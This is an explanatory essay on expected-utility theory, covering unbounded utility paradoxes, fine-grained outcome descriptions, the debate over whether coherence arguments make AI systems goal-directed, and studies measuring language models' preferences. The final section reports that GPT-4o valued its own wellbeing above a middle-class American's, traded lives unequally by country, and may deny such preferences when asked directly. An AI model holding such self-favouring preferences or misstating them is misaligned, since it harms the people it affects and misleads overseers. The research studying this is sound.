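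Agents with the Allais preferences would also pay to avoid free information. Russell and Isaacs conclude that anyone who accepts independence for this reason should also accept *Countable Independence*, which extends it to infinite mixtures. Under this principle, if each part of one mixture is at least as good as the matching part of another, the first mixture is at least as good as the second, and it is better if some part with positive probability is better. Lin's preferences violate it. Her ticket is a mixture of its prizes and also a mixture, in the same proportions, of infinitely many copies of itself. Since she prefers the ticket to every prize, the principle would require her to prefer the ticket to itself.

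Russell and Isaacs see little reason for the continuity axiom beyond easier mathematics, so they don't conclude that utility must be a bounded real number. Using a theorem from Russell's *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020), they show that complete and transitive preferences satisfy Countable Independence exactly when lists of bounded numbers, compared entry by entry, can represent them. If we add continuity, a single bounded number is enough.

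Petra rejects continuity, but her preferences still violate Countable Independence because her speck entry, −n, is unbounded below. To satisfy it, she would have to let the badness of specks level off, as Nora does. She could still give torture absolute priority over specks.

### A contradiction without utilities

*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function, completeness or even transitivity. It has three premises:

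- nobody prefers A to B and also B to A;
- there is an endless series of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, …, each worse than a coin toss between the next one and X₀;
- if every part of one infinite mixture is worse than the matching part of another, the first mixture is worse.

Consider the lottery

X = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + (1/16)X₄ + …

and replace every outcome by the coin toss that is better than it. The ½ share of X₀ becomes ¼X₀ + ¼X₁, the ¼ share of X₁ becomes ⅛X₀ + ⅛X₂, and so on. The new shares of X₀ add up to ½, and every other outcome ends up with the share it had before. The result is X again, so X is worse than X.

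It gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose the coin game has prizes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on. Multiplied by their probabilities, they contribute

0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + 2.53125 − …

Pairing the terms from the start gives −0.25, −0.5625 and so on, all negative, so the lottery is a mixture of smaller lotteries that are all worse than getting nothing. Leaving the first term on its own and pairing the rest gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.84375 and so on, all positive, so it is also a mixture of lotteries that are all better than getting nothing. An agent who thinks that a mixture of things better than nothing is better than nothing, and that a mixture of things worse than nothing is worse, has to rank this lottery as both better and worse than getting nothing.

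A utilitarian who puts no limit on how many people could be happy or miserable faces this problem. The simplest solution is to give up unbounded utility, but Christiano concedes that unboundedness is a fact about what people prefer, and that they may not be able to change it at will. One commenter quotes an older remark that "the utility function is not up for grabs."

### Small chances of enormous value

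In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting them is below one in 10²¹, so the person almost certainly dies that night.

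This is a chain argument like the one from torture to specks, except that it trades size against probability instead of numbers against intensity. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices must have one of three features:

- *recklessness*: for any certain gain, however good, and any chance, however tiny, some finite gain is large enough to make the chance better;
- *timidity*: sometimes no increase in a gain, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability;
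- a failure of transitivity.

An agent who maximizes expected utility is reckless about gains exactly when her utility function has no upper bound, and timid about them when it has one. Without an upper bound, for any certain prize x and any chance p, there is a prize with utility above u(x)/p, and she prefers a chance p of that prize to x. The same holds for losses and a lower bound. Omar, for example, would choose one certain torture over a 10⁻²¹ chance of more than 10²¹ tortures.

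The same choice arises in Buchak's theory of risk. An agent with her cautious function r(p) = p² prefers a chance p of a prize to x for certain if the prize's utility is above u(x)/p², and such a prize exists if utility has no ceiling. A reckless agent who gives up expected utility still faces the St. Petersburg problem. Beckstead and Thomas use recklessness to pick a series of prizes, each so large that a 1/2ⁿ chance of it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. The lottery over all of them is then better than every prize it contains, assuming transitivity and the principle that one lottery is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens.

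One of their arguments also leads to a bound, using only lotteries with at most two outcomes. Suppose someone wants to live as long as possible, and thinks that living happily forever would be better than any finite life. If she is reckless, she must prefer any chance of living forever, however small, to the certainty of any finite life, which violates continuity. If she satisfies the four axioms, the utility of living forever is a real number, and that number is an upper bound on the utilities of finite lives. She must therefore be timid about additional years of finite life.

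### Close to the ceiling

Bounded utility has costs of its own. Suppose ten billion years of happy life would bring someone very close to her ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas offer her two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | 10¹⁰ happy years | an hour of misery |
| Second toss | 10⁸⁰ happy years | an hour and one second of misery |

If her utility is close enough to its upper bound, the extra years on heads add less utility than one second of misery on tails takes away, so she chooses the first toss.

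Even with a ceiling on utility, an agent can favor strange bets on unlikely possibilities. In another of their examples, the people of Utopia have good records of a past as happy as their present, but can't exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true. Another would benefit a few people, but only if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that further benefits add very little utility. The second policy can therefore have the higher expected utility, even though it will almost certainly help nobody.

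Russell and Isaacs themselves find such cases compelling. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who observed that if utility is bounded, then for some future date, one should give up a thousand years of bliss starting on that date for a Snickers bar today. They also discuss a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any nonzero chance of extra life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem sensible, yet they let someone build a St. Petersburg lottery for him. Russell and Isaacs admit that they are not sure what to think.

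A very high ceiling helps with some of this, but it brings back part of the problem with tiny chances. Suppose someone values each happy year equally up to 10³⁰ years and places no value on years beyond that. She takes the devil's first thirty swaps and then stops, with a 97% chance of 10³⁰ years, which seems reasonable. But if the devil's first offer is a 10⁻²¹ chance of 10³⁰ years in exchange for her one certain year, she takes that too, because it is worth a billion years on average.

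### Keeping unbounded utility

One can keep unbounded utility by excluding the lotteries that cause the trouble, as several commenters on Christiano's essay suggest. The axioms require only that finite mixtures of permitted lotteries also be permitted, so an agent can allow lotteries with infinitely many outcomes as long as the extreme outcomes are improbable enough to keep the expected utility finite.

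Savage's axioms force utility to be bounded. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, replaced this restriction with truncation-continuity, a condition that allows any distribution with a finite average, such as a bell curve. The forum essay *Utility need not be bounded* also revises Savage's axioms to admit agents with unbounded utility, while still covering all of Savage's agents. In economics, *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2025) proves that an agent always has a best action under four assumptions, one of which excludes the St. Petersburg game.

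This restriction is reasonable for an economist modelling investments, but less satisfying as an account of rationality, because an agent can't choose what to be uncertain about. Christiano replies to the commenters that his actual beliefs about how many happy people there could be seem to give an infinite expectation, much as the St. Petersburg lottery does. He thinks allowing only lotteries with finitely many outcomes is no better, since parents whose child might face infinitely many different choices face infinitely many outcomes too.

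In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) allows infinite expectations but distinguishes between them. He sees bounding utility as having a serious drawback, because it changes how we rank even finite options. Instead he uses the *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. Adding 1 + 1 + 1 + … gives an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … gives 2ω. The St. Petersburg lottery is then worth ω, a half chance of it is worth ω/2, and doubling every prize makes it worth 2ω.

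Ord's method restores the preference for a higher chance of a better outcome, which was lost under the single value "infinity". It doesn't restore continuity, since pω is greater than 1 for every positive real number p. It also doesn't give Lin's ticket a fair price, and Lin would still make the trip to Long Beach. Russell and Isaacs point out that an outcome with a hyperreal utility above every finite number would be better than the ticket, which can pay only a finite sum, while an outcome with finite utility would be worse.

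Another possibility is to stop treating lotteries as equally good whenever they give the same outcomes the same probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show that unbounded utility can require this. Let Z be the utility won in the St. Petersburg lottery, which is 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼ and so on, and toss one more coin. Gamble X pays 2 on heads and 2Z on tails, while gamble Y pays 2Z on heads and 2 on tails. X and Y each offer the same outcomes as Z with the same probabilities, but together they always pay 2 more than twice Z. If values add up across gambles, X, Y and Z can't all be equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, however, describes a gamble only by the probabilities of its outcomes, so it has to treat all three as the same lottery.

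The debate is still open. Goodsell's *Decision theory unbound* (2024) treats the puzzles as a reason to re-examine the most basic principles connecting probability with value, and aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Other premises can even rule out an upper bound, as in *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), where an agent values a lottery at its expected utility minus a cost that depends on how many prizes it has. Her preferences violate independence, however, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery can change their numbers of prizes by different amounts.

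### Bounds and the dust specks

Nora's utility is bounded and she chooses the dust specks, but another agent with bounded utility can choose the torture. Suppose this second agent gives n specks a utility of −n/(n + 1000) and one torture a utility of −0.5. The utility of the specks never falls below −1, yet a thousand specks are exactly as bad as the torture, and the agent would choose the torture over any larger number.

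Unbounded utility also doesn't settle whether enough specks would be worse than one torture. Suppose a world with T tortures and n specks has utility −T − 0.5n/(n + 1000). This function is unbounded below because T can be arbitrarily large. But specks alone always leave utility above −0.5, while one torture lowers it to −1, so one torture is worse than any number of specks.

The argument for torture from ex ante Pareto also works if utility is bounded. It concerns a fixed group of 3^^^3 people, so if each person's utility has a lower bound, the sum does too, though an absurdly low one. Omar's expected utility can be infinitely negative only if the population has no limit, because a lottery could then cause 2ⁿ tortures with probability 1/2ⁿ for each n ≥ 1. He could avoid this by using −x/(x + 1) as his utility, where x is the total harm. He would still prefer one torture to more than a trillion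 specks. But he would no longer rank lotteries by their expected total harm, so like Nora he would have to give up ex ante Pareto.

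## If outcomes can be described in any detail, does the theorem rule anything out?

The theorem rules out many patterns of choice if someone fixes the list of outcomes before looking at the agent's choices, but none if they can revise the list afterwards. An outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, and she might care about almost anything, including the offer she turned down or the way a winner was picked. So when she seems to break an axiom, the description may have left out something that matters to her.

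### The parent and the coin

Nora's sister Clara has a son, a daughter and one car to give away. She finds it equally good if her son gets the car (S) or her daughter does (D), but she would rather toss a coin for it than hand it to either of them. Diamond used this kind of preference to argue against Harsanyi in 1967.

The toss, F, is the lottery 0.5S + 0.5D, and giving the car to her daughter is the same as the lottery 0.5D + 0.5D. If Clara prefers F to D, independence requires her to prefer S to D, but she is indifferent between them. No utilities can represent her preferences, because F's utility would be the average of u(S) and u(D), and an average can't be higher than both. She would have the same problem if she slightly favoured her daughter and still preferred the toss.

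Clara can reply that S and D leave out the fairness of the toss. Let S′ be "my son gets the car after a fair toss" and D′ the same for her daughter. The toss is then 0.5S′ + 0.5D′. If S and D each have a utility of 1, and S′ and D′ each have a utility of 1.1, the toss has a utility of 1.1 and independence holds.

The new description also explains why she tosses only once. Under the old description, if the coin lands for her son, she has S, and since she prefers F to S, she should keep tossing. Under the new one, she already has S′, which is as good as another toss.

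The forum essay *VNM expected utility theory* calls this the most natural repair, but warns that it undermines the theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care where the probabilities come from. The theorem also requires Clara to rank all lotteries over the outcomes, including some that can't happen. If S′ is an outcome, one lottery gives S′ for certain, so her son is sure to get the car through a fair toss that his sister might have won. Another gives S′ with a 99% chance and D′ with a 1% chance, although a fair toss would give each a 50% chance.

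Suppose she ranks only the lotteries that can occur. S′ and D′ are equally likely in each of these, because only a fair toss produces them. Her preferences then fix the sum of their utilities at 2.2, but not the two individual values. Utilities of 1.1 each represent her preferences, and so do 2 and 0.2. The split makes no difference to any choice she faces before the toss, but her utility function is no longer unique up to a positive affine transformation.

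The essay recommends a different theory, due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a theorem in the 1960s. The agent ranks propositions, such as "my son wins the car in a fair toss", and never has to rank a contradiction. An axiom called Averaging replaces independence. If two propositions can't both be true, "one or the other is true" must lie between them in value, or equal both if they are equally good. The drawback is again that the representation is not unique. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two probability functions can represent the same preferences in this theory and still disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

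The essay reads VNM preferences as "strong" preferences, which gives a simpler solution for parents who care only a little about fairness. If Clara merely lacks a strong preference between S and D, she can still prefer the toss as long as she gives up nothing for it. But independence doesn't allow her to strongly prefer a draw that gives each child a 49% chance of getting the car and leaves a 2% chance that nobody gets it. The reading therefore works for a parent who uses fairness to break ties, but not for one who would accept the 2% risk for the sake of a fair draw.

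### Explaining any choice away

Caring about fairness is reasonable, so Clara's repair looks innocent. But the same trick works for any choices at all. Recall the candidate who preferred contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Write A/B for "contract A, having turned down B". His three choices were

- A/B over B/A,
- B/C over C/B,
- C/A over A/C.

These six outcomes are all different, so there is no cycle. A utility of 1 for the three he chose and 0 for the other three represents his choices. The same method would work for someone who picked at random from each pair. The Allais choices become consistent in the same way if one of the outcomes is what Stefánsson writes as "£0 + disappointment".

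The candidate does take on a new commitment, because completeness requires him to rank A/B (taking contract A after rejecting B) against A/C (taking A after rejecting C). Nobody could give him that choice, since whichever he took, he would be rejecting contract A rather than B or C. So no behaviour could show that he ranks them wrongly.

If every apparent violation can be removed by describing the outcomes in more detail, no one can violate the axioms. One response is to limit which differences make two outcomes distinct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Broome, Philip Pettit and James Dreier among others on this question, distinguishes two kinds of limit.

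A normative limit concerns which outcomes an agent may reasonably tell apart. Suppose that which contract the candidate turned down gives him no reason to care about the one he gets. Then he must be indifferent between A/B and A/C, between B/A and B/C, and between C/A and C/B. His preferences become

A/B ≻ B/A ∼ B/C ≻ C/B ∼ C/A ≻ A/C ∼ A/B,

and the cycle is back.

Maurice has a better case. He stayed at home rather than go to Rome, but thought it cowardly to stay at home rather than go to the mountains. Staying at home may really be worse for him if he does it out of fear. Broome thinks that if the alternatives change what an option is like, its description should include this, and that transitivity holds whether or not they do. But Maurice has to be right that the difference matters, and saying so afterwards isn't enough.

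This response lets the axioms rule out some preferences again, but they no longer leave it entirely to the agent what to care about, because somebody has to judge whether her concerns are reasonable. That is easy for Clara and fairly easy for the candidate. It is harder for disappointment, because people who defend the Allais choices and people who condemn them may disagree about whether it is a reasonable concern. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a framework that at least makes the judgement explicit. It describes each option by its properties and separates the option's own properties from those that depend on the context of the choice. One can then state which properties may count.

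The other kind of limit is empirical, and consists in using the simplest description that fits the agent's preferences as a whole. If Clara also draws lots for household chores and gets angry at people who jump queues, then fairness explains a lot about her and belongs in the description. But if "having turned down B" explains one odd choice of contract and nothing else the candidate does, it is simpler to say that he made a mistake. This limit doesn't require anyone to judge what is worth caring about, but it gives no grounds for criticizing someone whose strange concerns are consistent.

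The philosopher Francesco Guala takes a different view, that the theory organises an agent's preferences rather than testing them. When Clara reaches for a coin, we learn that she cares about fairness and add that to the description of the outcomes. Many economists have held a similar "formalistic" interpretation. As Stefánsson explains it, utilities only represent and predict choices, and it doesn't matter what goes on in people's heads.

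This is a fair account of much of what economists do with the theorem. But critics object that we often want to explain a choice by saying that the person made it *because* it had the highest expected utility, and to recommend choices to people who haven't made them yet. Both require utilities that exist before the choice. If we work out Clara's utilities from whatever she does, she can't fail to follow the advice to "maximize expected utility".

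Detailed descriptions of outcomes also have legitimate uses. The description of an outcome can include who told a lie. Someone who refuses to tell one lie even to stop two other people from lying can therefore satisfy all four axioms. A theorem that ruled her out just because she cares who lies would rest on a disputed ethical assumption.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

Suppose outcomes are whole histories, each of which records everything that happens, including everything the agent does. If a robot chooses between pressing a left and a right button three times, there are eight possible histories. Suppose it presses left, right, right. If that history has a utility of 1 and the other seven have a utility of 0, the robot has maximized utility.

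This is only slightly harder when chance is involved. Suppose a red or a green light comes on at random before each press, and the robot presses left after red and right after green. A utility function can assign 1 to every history in which all three presses follow this rule, and 0 to the rest. The robot's expected utility is then 1 however likely each colour is, and no other way of pressing the buttons can do better. We can write such a function for any behaviour. A function that gives every history the same utility also works, since all choices are then equally good.

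In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against the argument that advanced AI systems will avoid dominated strategies and will therefore be *coherent*, meaning that they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Writers who make this argument typically add, as *There are no coherence theorems* notes, that such systems are likely to pursue goals, possibly dangerous ones.

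In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) restates Shah's objection before answering it. An agent is *goal-directed* if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A creature that twitches on the ground isn't goal-directed, and neither is one that always takes the option labelled "A". But each maximizes the expected value of some function over histories. So maximizing expected utility doesn't imply that a system pursues goals, let alone that it is dangerous.

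Whether an agent is caught in a money pump also depends on how outcomes are described. A tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up where she started, with less money. Grace remarks that the airline could call this a money pump, but the tourist wouldn't mind, because she wanted to see Paris. Similarly, Yudkowsky's traveller, who goes round in circles by taxi, is wasting her money only if she doesn't enjoy the ride.

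*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's logic technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that an agent with any history of behaviour could be coherent, because the agent might rank that history above all others.

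Grace accepts this too, but thinks people conclude too much from it. A loaded die can land on any face, but it is still useful to know that it is loaded. Similarly, coherence could make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without making any impossible.

Her second point is that an agent can look coherent from the outside without being coherent. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then takes $1 off in return for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for evenings only, when it could have kept the ordinary membership for $5. Suppose the program is actually driven by preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time. Then it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could say it wanted this exact series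 of purchases. If it can notice this and change, it has a reason to.

Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

Grace illustrates where pressure to become coherent would lead with a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it becomes more consistent, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls for its own sake, or wanting to ride a dolphin. Grace expects the creature to become more goal-directed, because it will want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in pursuing it. The pressure might come from the system itself, from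 the people who build it, or from competition with less wasteful systems.

Grace admits that nobody knows how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also doesn't apply to every odd preference. A creature that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days has no inner conflict to resolve. Its owner, who would never pay more than $13 for a red ball, might still want to change the creature after it pays $15 for one on a Tuesday.

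If Shah's point is that the axioms alone don't predict goals, Grace's reply doesn't refute it. Her argument depends on the assumption that AI systems start out with preferences for ordinary things like money, points or clicks, and that something corrects them when they waste these. That may well be true. If developers train a system by scoring its results, going round in circles will usually lower its score. But this is a fact about training, and it would support the same prediction without the theorem.

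One could try to get the prediction from the axioms by adding a rule that utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, not on how it came about. The traveller in the taxi would then count as irrational, but so would someone who wants to run a marathon and not just stand at the finishing line with a medal and a false memory of the race. The axioms allow her goal, and a rule that forbade it would exclude much of what people care about.

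### Fixing the outcomes first

The axioms do rule things out when the outcomes are fixed in advance. Suppose someone chooses between each pair of three outcomes, with no ties. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns of choice, and transitivity rules out the two that are cycles. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs and so 2⁴⁵ patterns, about 35 trillion. Only 10!, or 3,628,800, of these are transitive, because each transitive pattern corresponds to one way of ordering the ten outcomes. Transitivity therefore excludes all but about one pattern in ten million. The trick with the rejected contracts would make every excluded pattern consistent with the axioms.

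Lotteries add further restrictions, since two indifferences were enough to settle all Nora's preferences between lotteries over her four evenings. If she then chooses differently, she has violated an axiom, she has changed her mind, or the four descriptions left out something she cares about. Any test of the axioms therefore also tests whether the descriptions include everything the agent cares about.

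### Tests of language models

Researchers have run tests of this kind on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

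The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This matters for Shah's argument because a model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome exactly half the time, so the test would record it as indifferent between all of them. Under a description fine enough to include the letter, the model might count as preferring to answer "A", but the researchers had decided beforehand to ignore the letter.

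Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues didn't look for a single fixed utility. They treated the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that a model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks the better outcome about 84% of the time. The better these numbers predict a model's choices, the closer it comes to having one consistent ranking.

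The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss decided each pair. But random triples are a fairly easy test, because three unrelated outcomes are often far apart in value. Cycles are more likely among outcomes that are close in value but differ in several respects, like the candidate's contracts.

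The results are weaker evidence about completeness. The researchers counted a model as more complete if it chose more decisively and consistently, but forced choices can hide a preferential gap, as they could in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

They compared the utility of a lottery, such as a coin toss between $100 and nothing, with the average utility of its prizes, inferring both from a model's choices. They did the same for uncertain events without stated odds. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should have about the same utility as the average of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by how likely each is. In both cases the gap shrank as models became more capable.

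This is stricter than a test of the four axioms. The theorem defines utilities by choices between gambles, whereas these utilities come from how often a model picks one outcome over another, and the two scales could differ. Suppose a model satisfies all the axioms, and the utilities that researchers infer from its choice frequencies are the squares of its VNM utilities. A coin toss between outcomes with utilities 1 and 0 has a VNM utility of 0.5, so the researchers would give it 0.25. The average of the two outcomes on their scale is 0.5, so they would record an error of 0.25 even though the model violates no axiom. A shrinking gap is therefore good evidence that a model comes close to maximizing expected utility, but a large gap wouldn't prove that it violates an axiom.

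Two further tests bear on the dispute between Shah and Grace. In the first, the researchers checked whether models value situations as means to ends. They wrote 20 small scenarios in which a starting situation leads to a good or bad result with some probability. If the good result is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a model that values starting situations only for their results should assign 0.7 to one with a 70% chance of the good result and 0.2 to one with a 20% chance. Larger models came closer to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. In the second test, a simple statistical predictor could estimate an outcome's utility from the numbers that a network computes while reading about that outcome, and it did so better for larger models.

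Both results show more than outward coherence could. The first is direct evidence of something like goals, which the four axioms don't require. The second suggests that the preferences correspond to something inside the network, which Grace's argument requires, although finding information inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose.

The evidence about free choices is weaker. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility just over 60% of the time. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures don't describe today's systems.

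The models also departed from stationarity, which implies a constant discount rate. People sometimes confuse this condition with the axioms, but none of the four requires it. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose between $1,000 now and another sum in up to five years, it discounted the future *hyperbolically*, meaning its discount rate fell as the delay grew. Larger models fitted this pattern better and a constant discount rate worse. So models moved away from stationarity as they came closer to maximizing expected utility.

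The researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of N lives from each country, then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny preferring people from one country to people from another.

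A logarithmic curve also has odd consequences. If GPT-4o's VNM utilities were logarithmic in the number of lives, the model would be indifferent between ten lives for certain and a coin toss between one life and a hundred, because ln 1 is 0 and ln 10 is half of ln 100.

The ten-to-one rate also depends on what the descriptions leave out. "N lives from this country" describes only part of a possible world, and a model has to fill in the rest. It may value Americans less, or it may assume that the people differ in age or in how likely they are to get help from elsewhere. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding the missing details and asking again.
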